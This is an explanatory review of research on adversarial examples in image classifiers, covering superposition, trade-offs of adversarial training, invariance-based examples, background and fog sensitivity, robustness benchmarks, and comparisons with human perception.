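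For three classes, the network could also avoid the problem by spacing the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, since a₃ would then affect the other two scores equally. A linear network can avoid the problem this way only if it has just one fewer dimension than there are classes. If it has at least two fewer, some change to the evidence will alter which class has the most evidence without altering any of the scores.

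Stevinson and colleagues worked out the most efficient attack on a linear network of this kind. To push an input from class s to class t within a Euclidean budget, the attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

v_i · (v_t − v_s)

In the example, this gives −1, 1 and 1.4 for the three classes, so the largest change goes to the unrelated third class. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On small trained networks, the cosine similarity between the formula's predictions and the attacks that PGD found was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty dimensions.

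Their task comes closest so far to a clean test of whether removal is enough. The inputs contain only evidence for the classes, so no pattern needs removing. Clean data are still not enough, at least in this setting, because an attacker can fool a network that has too few dimensions.

The same may not hold for photographs. A standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 1,000 classes but only 512 numbers in the last layer before the scores, so the classes must share directions. The same design on CIFAR-10 has 512 numbers for ten classes, so crowding among the classes can't be the problem, although the network may also represent many other features. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and they expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

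### What adversarial training does to superposition

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. In August 2025, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then tries to rebuild the input:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network represents more features when fewer are active at a time, because the features then interfere less often. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition. They trained 30 networks, varying the share of features active in the inputs from all of them to one in ten, and attacked each network with changes a tenth as long as the average input.

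Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The main exception was when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs, where one feature pushes its partner's reading below zero and ReLU sets it to zero. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the average interference between features was about twice as high with standard training as with adversarial training.

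The evidence from real networks is weaker because nobody knows their features or how to control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity with a few patterns from a long list. On ImageNet, the autoencoders described robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than standard ones. PGD attacks raised the average number of active patterns in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

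Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for the better descriptions except lower superposition. But robust networks may also discard fine detail, which would leave an autoencoder with less to describe whether or not the remaining features interfere. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they relied on indirect measures and can't say how much superposition contributes in real networks.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated relationship. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the features that a layer effectively uses. With p_i for feature i's share of the layer's total activity, the count is

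F = exp( −Σ p_i · ln p_i )

If ten features each have 10% of the activity, F is 10. If one has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, F is about 1.65. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a value above 1 means the layer uses more features than it has neurons.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased this measure while making the network more robust. This happened on simple tasks when the network had plenty of capacity. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, adversarial training reduced the number of features. The pattern held for several network designs on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10.

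This is strong evidence against the simple claim that networks become robust by reducing superposition. It doesn't rule out interference as a cause, because F measures how many features share the activity and how evenly they share it, but not the angles between their directions. A network could use more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlap. Gorton and Lewis had also noticed that some of their adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

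### Seventy features dropped

None of these experiments showed which features adversarial training gives up. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (August 2026) used the same toy network but decided in advance which features would be fragile. He multiplied 30 of the 100 input features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust.

The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 and kept the other 30 at all four sparsity levels Elimadi tested, which ranged from 10% to 22% of features active at once. At the two sparser levels, standard training dropped none. Elimadi concludes that superposition falls as a side effect, because adversarial training drops the fragile features and leaves the network with fewer to represent.

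The match is exact, but the design made it likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or at least five times the size of an active non-robust feature. An attacker could therefore outweigh any of the 70 non-robust features, while a robust feature was about six times the size of the budget at the sparsest level and four times at the densest. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from a range where adversarial training was already known to drop more features. At the very sparse end, which he left out, both kinds of training kept every feature.

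His measurements of interference are harder to use. He reports that the dropped features overlapped more harmfully with other features, but a dropped feature has almost no weight in the network. Its direction is mostly what remains after training has shrunk it, so its angle to other features may mean little.

The toy network also reconstructs its input without assigning a class, so "non-robust" here just means faint. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The experiment shows that adversarial training can pick out fragile features when they are separate from the robust ones. If the fragile features are pieces of the robust ones, as Springer and colleagues argue, the two may not divide cleanly.

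### Experiments that could settle the dispute

A researcher could test removal directly with Elimadi's data by deleting the 70 fragile features from the inputs and using standard training on the other 30, first with 20 internal dimensions and then with 30. Both networks should resist attack if fragile features are the whole problem, but if superposition is a separate cause, the network with 20 dimensions should still be easier to attack than the one with 30.

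A version of this experiment with images would be more convincing. Researchers could use computer graphics to render animals, controlling shape, texture and colour so that only shape predicts the class. They would then not have to rely on a robust network to filter out the texture. If standard training still produced a fragile network, they could check whether attacks were changing small parts of the shape, as entanglement predicts. Varying the network's width would show how much superposition contributes.

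An easier test, using only existing methods, would be to repeat the relabelling experiment with attacks on a network trained on robustified images. If a new network trained on the resulting images recognized real photographs well above chance under fixed labels, the attacks must have used predictive patterns that the filter had left in the data. If it learned nothing useful, the weakness would more likely lie in the network, and better filtering would probably not fix it.

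## Are networks trained on robust features more susceptible?

Adversarially trained networks are clearly less susceptible to small input changes than standard ones. But several groups argue that the same training makes a network more likely to keep its answer when the true label changes. Others have found that it increases reliance on backgrounds, or that it lowers accuracy in fog.

### A training radius that crosses the true boundary

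In adversarial training, a network is trained to give every image within the perturbation budget of a training example that example's label. This is correct only if all of those images have the same true label, which the training procedure doesn't check.

Suppose an image is a single number, and its true class is A above 0 and B below 0. A training example at 0.2 belongs to A. With a training radius of 0.3, the network must answer "A" everywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. A network that meets this goal perfectly therefore misclassifies every input between −0.1 and 0, where the true class is B. A standard robustness test would count these errors as successes, because it uses the label of the original example.

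More generally, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different true class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : x + δ belongs to another class }

A network that labels x correctly and gives the same label to every image within ε of x must mislabel at least one of those images if ε is larger than ε*(x). The mislabeled image is an invariance-based adversarial example. The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which showed a set of visibly different images to which an ImageNet network assigned exactly the same 1,000 probabilities. That was an ordinary, competitive network, so robust training isn't the only source of the problem, but it may add to it.

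A smaller radius avoids these errors but leaves others. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the conflict to a mismatch between pixel distance and human judgement. Suppose the example also had a second number, for brightness, which had no effect on the true class. With a radius below 0.2, a change of 0.5 in brightness could still fool the network. With a radius above 0.2, the network would have to make mistakes when the first number changes. They proved that finding a distance measure without this conflict is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a measure would make it possible to label any image correctly by comparing it with one example from each class.

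The argument also requires training examples of different classes to be far apart, because otherwise the network could not learn too wide a radius. If the data included an example of class B at −0.2, the network would have to answer "B" up to 0.1 and "A" from −0.1 upwards, which is impossible. Handwritten digits meet this condition unusually well, because their pixels are nearly all black or white and two different digits usually differ by almost the full range in at least one pixel.

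### Digits that change class

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested the argument on MNIST, and the same researchers extended the work in the 2020 paper led by Tramèr. One of their examples is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It is robust to most changes smaller than half the pixel range, because these rarely flip a pixel. But someone can add grey strokes, just below the midpoint, to a 1 so that people see a 4. Rounding erases the strokes, so the classifier still labels the image a 1.

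To make altered digits for other networks, the researchers used this procedure:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits of other classes by small amounts, and find the version closest to the 8. It might be a 3.
3. Keep only the pixels where the two differ by more than half the range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model to pick the most convincing 3.

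This version tries to change as few pixels as possible. The other version limits the change in each pixel's value to 0.3 or 0.4, and moves every pixel as far towards the other digit as that limit allows. Neither version uses any information about the network under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The version that changes few pixels altered 26 of the 784 on average, and people's answer changed for 55 of 100 images. With the limits of 0.3 and 0.4, people's answer changed for 21% and 37% of images. The hand-made digits changed it more often, for 26% and 88%. Tramèr and colleagues say that an image counted only if at least 70% of people agreed on the new label. But the 2019 paper reports 48 images at that threshold, so the 55 probably includes every image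 whose most common answer changed.

The table shows how often networks agreed with people on the automatically altered digits that had changed class.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.3 per value | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Generative model of each digit, with rounded pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |

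Two other robust networks also did worse than the standard one in every column. The radius argument applies most directly to the network trained with a limit of 0.3 and tested on digits altered within that limit. It withstood 92% of ordinary attacks of that size but misclassified all of the roughly 21 digits that had changed class. The standard network classified about seven of them correctly.

The standard network still failed on most of these digits, so robust training seems to make an existing weakness worse. The size of the effect depends on the network used for comparison. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the digits with few changed pixels and on none of those at 0.3. The first adversarially trained network in the table did no worse, with 56% and 0%. The 2020 comparison, which used a ResNet-18 as the undefended network, is much stronger evidence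 of an effect.

Another test used a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel value. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that limit, the network kept the original label for 96%, but its label matched people's for only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made digits, its label matched people's for 12%. People had changed their answers for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so the network apparently missed nearly every change of class. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change has made that label wrong.

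Tramèr and colleagues then trained networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even networks with limits below 0.1 did worse than the standard one. A network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD) at 0.3, yet it was more likely than a standard network to miss a change of class at 0.3 or above. The radius argument doesn't explain this, because the network's training didn't require a constant answer that far from the original digit.

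### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the networks learn overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive changes large enough to alter the true class. In MNIST, for example, a high number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, but an 8 drawn with thin strokes is still an 8 despite having fewer bright pixels.

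Their mathematical model shows how such a feature can mislead. The sign of x₁ defines the true class, and x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5. x₂ is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the collected examples. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ therefore has 99% robust accuracy by the usual measure, but its prediction stays the same whenever the attacker changes the true class.

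x₂ is an excellent robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because that definition doesn't require a pattern to be part of what people mean by the class. Relying on a robust feature is therefore the weakness in this model.

It is unclear whether standard training on robustified images has the same effect, because these experiments used networks that were designed or trained to be robust. The radius argument doesn't apply directly, since standard training doesn't require a network to give the same answer for all images near each training image. But a filter based on a robust network would keep features like x₂, and a new network could learn them from the rebuilt images. Researchers could check this by testing the new network on the altered digits.

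Tramèr and colleagues partly fixed the problem by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training, which should make it harder for networks to rely on accidental patterns. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than the standard network.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) added altered digits to the training data. The algorithm often assigned the wrong labels, so they had ten people relabel 500 digits. They then tested the networks on the hand-made digits from the earlier study.

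| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD at 0.3 | Hand-made digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training again made the network worse at detecting changes of class. Training on both kinds of example together reversed more than half of this decline but lowered ordinary robustness by about ten points. The last two columns are based on only 100 images each, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

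### Smaller budgets and photographs

A limit of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand such large changes. At 8/255, a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, so ε*(x) is larger than the training radius for nearly every photograph, and the radius argument predicts no errors.

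The margin is limited, however. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Some defences already train at 32/255. On ImageNet, a pattern limited to 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

A limit on Euclidean distance works poorly for small objects, because replacing one changes few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible. A network whose prediction stayed the same under every change of that size would misclassify the pineapple, but making it sensitive to all such changes would make it respond to the noise too.

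The radius argument therefore gives little reason to expect harm at the perturbation budgets commonly used today. But on digits, the harm began well below the radius at which classes change, so it could also occur in photographs at these budgets.

### From a goose to a terrier

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of insensitivity using photographs. Their method, Level Set Traversal, turns one photograph into another while trying to keep the network's answer the same.

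It uses the fact that a small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss, and so the network's confidence, almost unchanged. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so only one of 150,528 independent directions is off limits at each step. To turn a goose into a Scottish terrier, the method works like this:

1. Start with the photograph of the goose, x, and choose a photograph of a terrier, t, as the target.
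2. Compute the difference d = t − x and the gradient g of the loss for "goose".
3. Remove the part of d that lies along g, and move the image by 1% of what is left.
4. Take a tiny step against g, of at most 0.002 per value, to restore any confidence lost in step 3.
5. Stop if confidence in "goose" has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise return to step 2, for up to 400 rounds.

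In symbols, step 3 is

x ← x + 0.01 · ( d − g · (g · d)/‖g‖² )

After 400 steps that each cover 1% of the remaining distance, about 2% (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of the original distance is left. The image therefore ends up very close to the terrier unless the gradient blocks much of the movement.

With a standard ResNet-50, the final image looked like the terrier, but the network still classified it as "goose" with high confidence. The network also classified the images along the straight line between the goose and the final image as "goose". The researchers repeated the search for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five targets. They compared standard networks with ones adversarially trained at 4/255, including DeiT-S, a small vision transformer.

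| Measure | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | DeiT-S, standard | DeiT-S, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical difference from the target, per value | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.046 |
| Largest difference at any value | 0.046 | 0.746 | 0.116 | 0.821 |
| Confidence on the starting photograph | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Average confidence across the triangle | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
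| Share of the triangle within 0.1 of starting confidence | 51% | 79% | 67% | 43% |

Adversarial training does better in the first two rows. For the standard ResNet-50, no value in the final image differed from the real terrier by more than about 12/255, so the image is an ordinary sensitivity-based adversarial example of a terrier, although the search started from a goose. With the adversarially trained network, the search couldn't get nearly as close to the target, and faint traces of the starting photograph sometimes remained visible.

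The last two rows describe blends of three images, which form a triangle with the goose at one corner and two final images, such as a terrier and a meerkat, at the others. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was much more confident in "goose" across this triangle than the standard one, although it was less confident on the goose itself. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes insensitivity worse. On CIFAR-10, the confidence of three adversarially trained networks fell by no more than 0.1 from its starting value in over 99% of the triangle, compared with 81% for a standard network. But adversarial training had mostly the opposite effect on DeiT-S.

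It's also unclear how many of these answers are wrong, because nobody asked people what they saw in the blends. Near the goose corner, "goose" is correct, and an equal blend of three animals has no obvious right answer. The clear errors are on the opposite side of the triangle, between the terrier and the meerkat. The robust ResNet-50 may still answer "goose" there because its final images contain larger traces of a goose, which survive blending. The standard network's fainter changes may work only in the image they were made for.

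### Why the measurements disagree

Borji found in 2026 that adversarial training neither helped nor harmed resistance to the inverted attack, which makes a large change to an image while keeping the network's label the same. At the largest distance, the attack succeeded on 100% of images, both for an undefended ResNet-18 and for an adversarially trained one with 45% accuracy under ordinary PGD. Across the defences tested, the correlation between ordinary robustness and resistance to the inverted attack was about −0.02.

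Borji concludes that the two weaknesses are unrelated, but the test could hardly have shown a relationship because the success rates varied so little. At the largest distance, the attack succeeded almost every time against every defence. On MNIST the success rate didn't vary at all, so the correlation was undefined. Comparing how recognizable the images remained to people might have revealed a difference that didn't show up in the success rate.

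Salvatore and colleagues found that the perceptual manifolds of robust networks have far fewer dimensions than those of non-robust networks, which seems to conflict with the digit experiments. Their finding suggests that robust networks confidently classify fewer meaningless images. But robust networks could still miss the change from a 3 to a 5. The finding doesn't rule this out, because Salvatore and colleagues started their searches from static, while the altered digits and the traversal started from real images.

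The studies also set different standards for confidence. The 90% threshold for a perceptual manifold is higher than the confidence robust networks usually have in correct answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the drop from each network's starting confidence, which averaged between 63% and 75% for the robust CIFAR-10 networks, so a blend could easily pass their test but fall short of the 90% threshold.

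Both findings could be true even with the same threshold. A region can be thin in most of the 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image but broad in the few that connect one photograph to another. A triangle has only two dimensions, so filling it adds almost nothing to the region's dimension.

The results are therefore compatible. Adversarial training makes it harder to cause a wrong answer by changing a photograph slightly, but it can also make a network keep its original answer longer as one object turns into another. The evidence for the second effect is good for digits and mixed for photographs.

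### Greater reliance on backgrounds

Robust training may also make networks rely more on spurious features, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. These features, such as the grassy background in many photographs of cows, often appear with a class but don't define it.

They explain this with a linear model, in which the most an attacker can shift the output is

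ε · ‖w‖_q

where w is the list of weights and the norm q depends on the type of attack. For a Euclidean attack, it is the Euclidean length of w. Suppose the model can give the object a weight of 1, or give the object and the background 0.5 each. The length is 1 in the first case and √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 in the second, so using the background reduces the attacker's effect by 29%. The model can gain from this even if the background adds no information.

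If an attack can change each pixel by only a limited amount, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 whether all the weight is on the object's feature or some is shared with the background feature, so sharing doesn't improve robustness. It helps only if the background feature varies on a larger scale than the object's feature and so needs less weight.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against Euclidean attacks and ten against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from a random class and measured the difference in accuracy. Nine of the ten Euclidean networks had a larger gap than standard networks, but only five of the other ten did. In the most extreme case, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms,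 compared with 9.7% for standard training. In a separate test with birds on land or water backgrounds, all ten Euclidean networks and six of the other ten had a larger gap than the standard network of the same design.

The evidence is strong for networks trained on perturbations with a limited Euclidean size, but weak for those trained with the more common limit on the change to each pixel value. Robust networks also lost more accuracy than expected on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in people's homes. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as the background, so backgrounds may not account for the whole loss.

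Moayeri and colleagues also showed that spurious features can improve robust accuracy. They gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class. The more closely the tint matched, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the tint too. Like Tramèr and colleagues' x₂, the tint is useful and robust but has nothing to do with what the picture shows.

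### Weakness to fog and low contrast

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling some everyday changes to images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) set out to explain a finding by Ford and colleagues that adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with noise and many kinds of blur, but lowered it on images with fog or reduced contrast. With the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy fell from 85.66% to 55.29%.

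Yin and colleagues attribute this to spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness and colour vary across an image. Edges and fine texture have high frequencies, while broad patches of light and dark have low ones. Noise has more of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies. They propose that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which makes it more vulnerable to changes in those patterns.

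To test this, they added noise of a fixed Euclidean length at different frequencies. With noise only at the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. At high frequencies, the adversarially trained network did far better. Its weakness therefore depends on the kind of change. This fits the results of Mouton and colleagues, who found that adversarially trained networks usually did better on degraded medical images overall. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs fell only in line with ordinary accuracy, but an overall score can hide losses on fog if gains on noise offset them.

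Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise but worse at recognizing objects in fog, with accuracy falling from 74.3% to 46.3% in the most severe fog. Training with AutoAugment, a varied set of image edits chosen to raise ordinary accuracy, improved results on nearly all the corruptions.

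Later work supports the basic pattern. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) again found that adversarially trained networks coped well with noise but poorly with fog and contrast changes, while networks with components modelled on human vision did very well on all of these. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) directly controlled which frequencies a network responds to. On ImageNet photographs, responding mainly to low frequencies helped most against blur, while responding to a broad range helped more with weather and digital corruptions.

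## How far robust networks remain from human vision

Many of the failures described so far count as failures only because people would have answered differently. Researchers have also tested people and robust networks on the same images. On photographs with small perturbations, the best CIFAR-10 network is roughly 17 points behind people. On images designed to make robust networks disagree with each other, the networks agree with people only about half the time, largely because of how the researchers chose the images.

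### The current records

The table compares the most robust networks in Croce and colleagues' RobustBench lists with the ordinary networks they include as baselines.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |
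| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Robust networks seem to lose almost no accuracy in these figures only because the standard networks are old designs. The best standard networks reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, according to *VanillaBench*, while the ten most robust networks average 93.65% and 77.94%. Even compared with standard networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

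The best robust accuracy reported on ImageNet is higher than the leaderboard shows. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255 with a network of a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned images. The largest networks in earlier work on adversarial training had about 200 million weights. To save computation, the team did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

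Progress on CIFAR-10 has been much slower. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to every image, smoothed it with a filter that keeps sharp edges, and passed the result to an adversarially trained network. The network scored 74.32% under AutoAttack, slightly above the leaderboard's best of 73.71%. But random noise can interfere with attacks that follow gradients, and the score was 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. For this reason, RobustBench doesn't accept defences that use randomness. The method's main advantage is that it needed only about 35% of the computation used to train the 73.71% network.

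*VanillaBench* also lists a CIFAR-10 network with 75.28% robust accuracy, but RobustBench's table gives the same network 73.10%. The RobustBench leaderboard is meant to show the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, so a stronger attack than AutoAttack may explain the difference. Either way, the record has barely changed since 2024.

### What more computation would buy

The 73.71% network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who asked in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* why such a simple dataset remains unsolved. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula to the loss:

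loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones, to estimate what would happen with perfect synthetic images.

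The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with more than 10^21 for the record network. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

Within the range of the experiments, the formula worked well. A network chosen with it had 79 million weights and reached 71.59%, using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and scored 70.69%. The 90% ceiling is much less certain. All the experiments together used a little more than 10^22 operations by the researchers' count, so the estimate extrapolates a very long way, and it covers only one family of networks on one dataset. Wang and colleagues' large gain from scale suggests that ImageNet networks, at least,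 were still far from any ceiling.

### Attacks that fool people too

If the ceiling is real, something must make the last 10% of images impossible to classify. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attacks were changing what the images showed. To check this, three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test photographs, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's record-setting network.

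The three people classified about 64% of these attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44.12% correctly. People's accuracy was 25% lower than on the same photographs before the attack. If we assume that people and GPT-4 would classify all the other test images correctly, people's average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%. The GPT-4 result is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

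Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of its four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, and some of those showed no clear object. For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network.

| Test images | Record network | People (estimate) |
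|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both the network's score and the human score by about six points, so the gap stays at 17 points. The benchmark therefore understates the network's robustness, but not the gap.

The human figures are rough. They come from only three raters, all from one team, and the validity rule raises the human score by removing images because people got them wrong. The images were also harder than average, since the network misclassifies 6.32% of test photographs (632 of them) without any attack. The comparison also favours people because the attack targeted only the network.

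The 280 images are also relevant to Tramèr and colleagues' argument that a training radius can cross the true boundary between classes. At a radius of 8/255, this seemed to affect almost no photographs. If people do see another class in these images, it affects up to 3% of the test set, and a network that kept its original prediction on them would be wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create such images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches the wrong label.

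Attacks that also fool people are partly a sign of progress. A robust network ignores many faint patterns, so an attack has to change something larger, which people are more likely to notice. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) on larger photographs, in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on non-robust ones.

### Images that divide robust networks

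Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near the training photographs. Elsewhere, two equally robust networks could separate lions from race cars quite differently, and neither would necessarily do it the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images on which robust networks disagree, then asked people what the images showed.

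In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte experimented with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, adjusting pixels directly to create images that two networks classified differently. People tended to agree with the robust network when the other was a standard one. When both networks were robust, the images often showed nothing recognizable, so people's answers were little help in comparing the networks.

Reznik and colleagues avoided the problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce. They used BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet and turns a list of 128 numbers and a choice of classes into a picture. The four networks under test were adversarially trained at 4/255 and had robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). The procedure went like this:

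1. Choose two of the four networks and give each a different target class, say "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Generate 22 pictures from slightly different inputs, blending the two classes.
3. Score each picture by how confidently each network gives its own target class.
4. Shift the inputs towards those of the best pictures and return to step 2, for up to 500 rounds.

In symbols, with p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities from the two networks and A and B for their targets, the search minimizes

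−ln p₁(A | x) − ln p₂(B | x)

which approaches zero only when both networks are sure of their conflicting answers. The search needs no gradients, so a network can't appear more human-like just because its gradients are uninformative.

Reznik and colleagues compared four networks in all six possible pairs. For each pair, there were 56 ways to assign a different class to each network from the eight in the study. They ran eight searches for each combination and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 1,008. Such disagreements were easy to find, and the planned searches supplied 991 of the images, with a few extra runs supplying the other 17.

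Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgments. With no time limit, they chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Who predicts a person's choice | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to divide it from another network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
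| Each of the four networks | Made to divide two other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Each of 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine people | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

People's uncertainty doesn't explain the low scores in the first row. On images where all ten people gave the same answer, the four networks agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, agreement was between 48.0% and 52.6%. On a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and also accounts for the networks' confidence, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly (0.10 and 0.15), and the transformers showed no clear match.

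### Why the networks scored 50%

The four networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, however well or badly they match human vision. For each image, people had to choose between two networks' conflicting answers, so every choice agreed with one network and disagreed with the other. If people sided with the first network 80% of the time, the second could score only 20%.

Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, with enough random variation to match the disagreement among real people. That network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images made to divide it from the others, so if one of the four networks had categories close to people's, it would have stood out. None did, and people did not clearly favour either network in any of the six pairs.

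The experiment also shows that the four networks are not all close to human vision. Whenever the two robust networks disagreed about an image on which all ten people agreed, at least one of the networks preferred a class that nobody saw.

The 50% applies only to the images the search found, and the search looked for the worst cases, much as an ordinary attack does. It doesn't mean that robust networks misjudge half of all images. Results for the 17 networks that played no part in making the images are a better guide to how far robust networks generally differ from people. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

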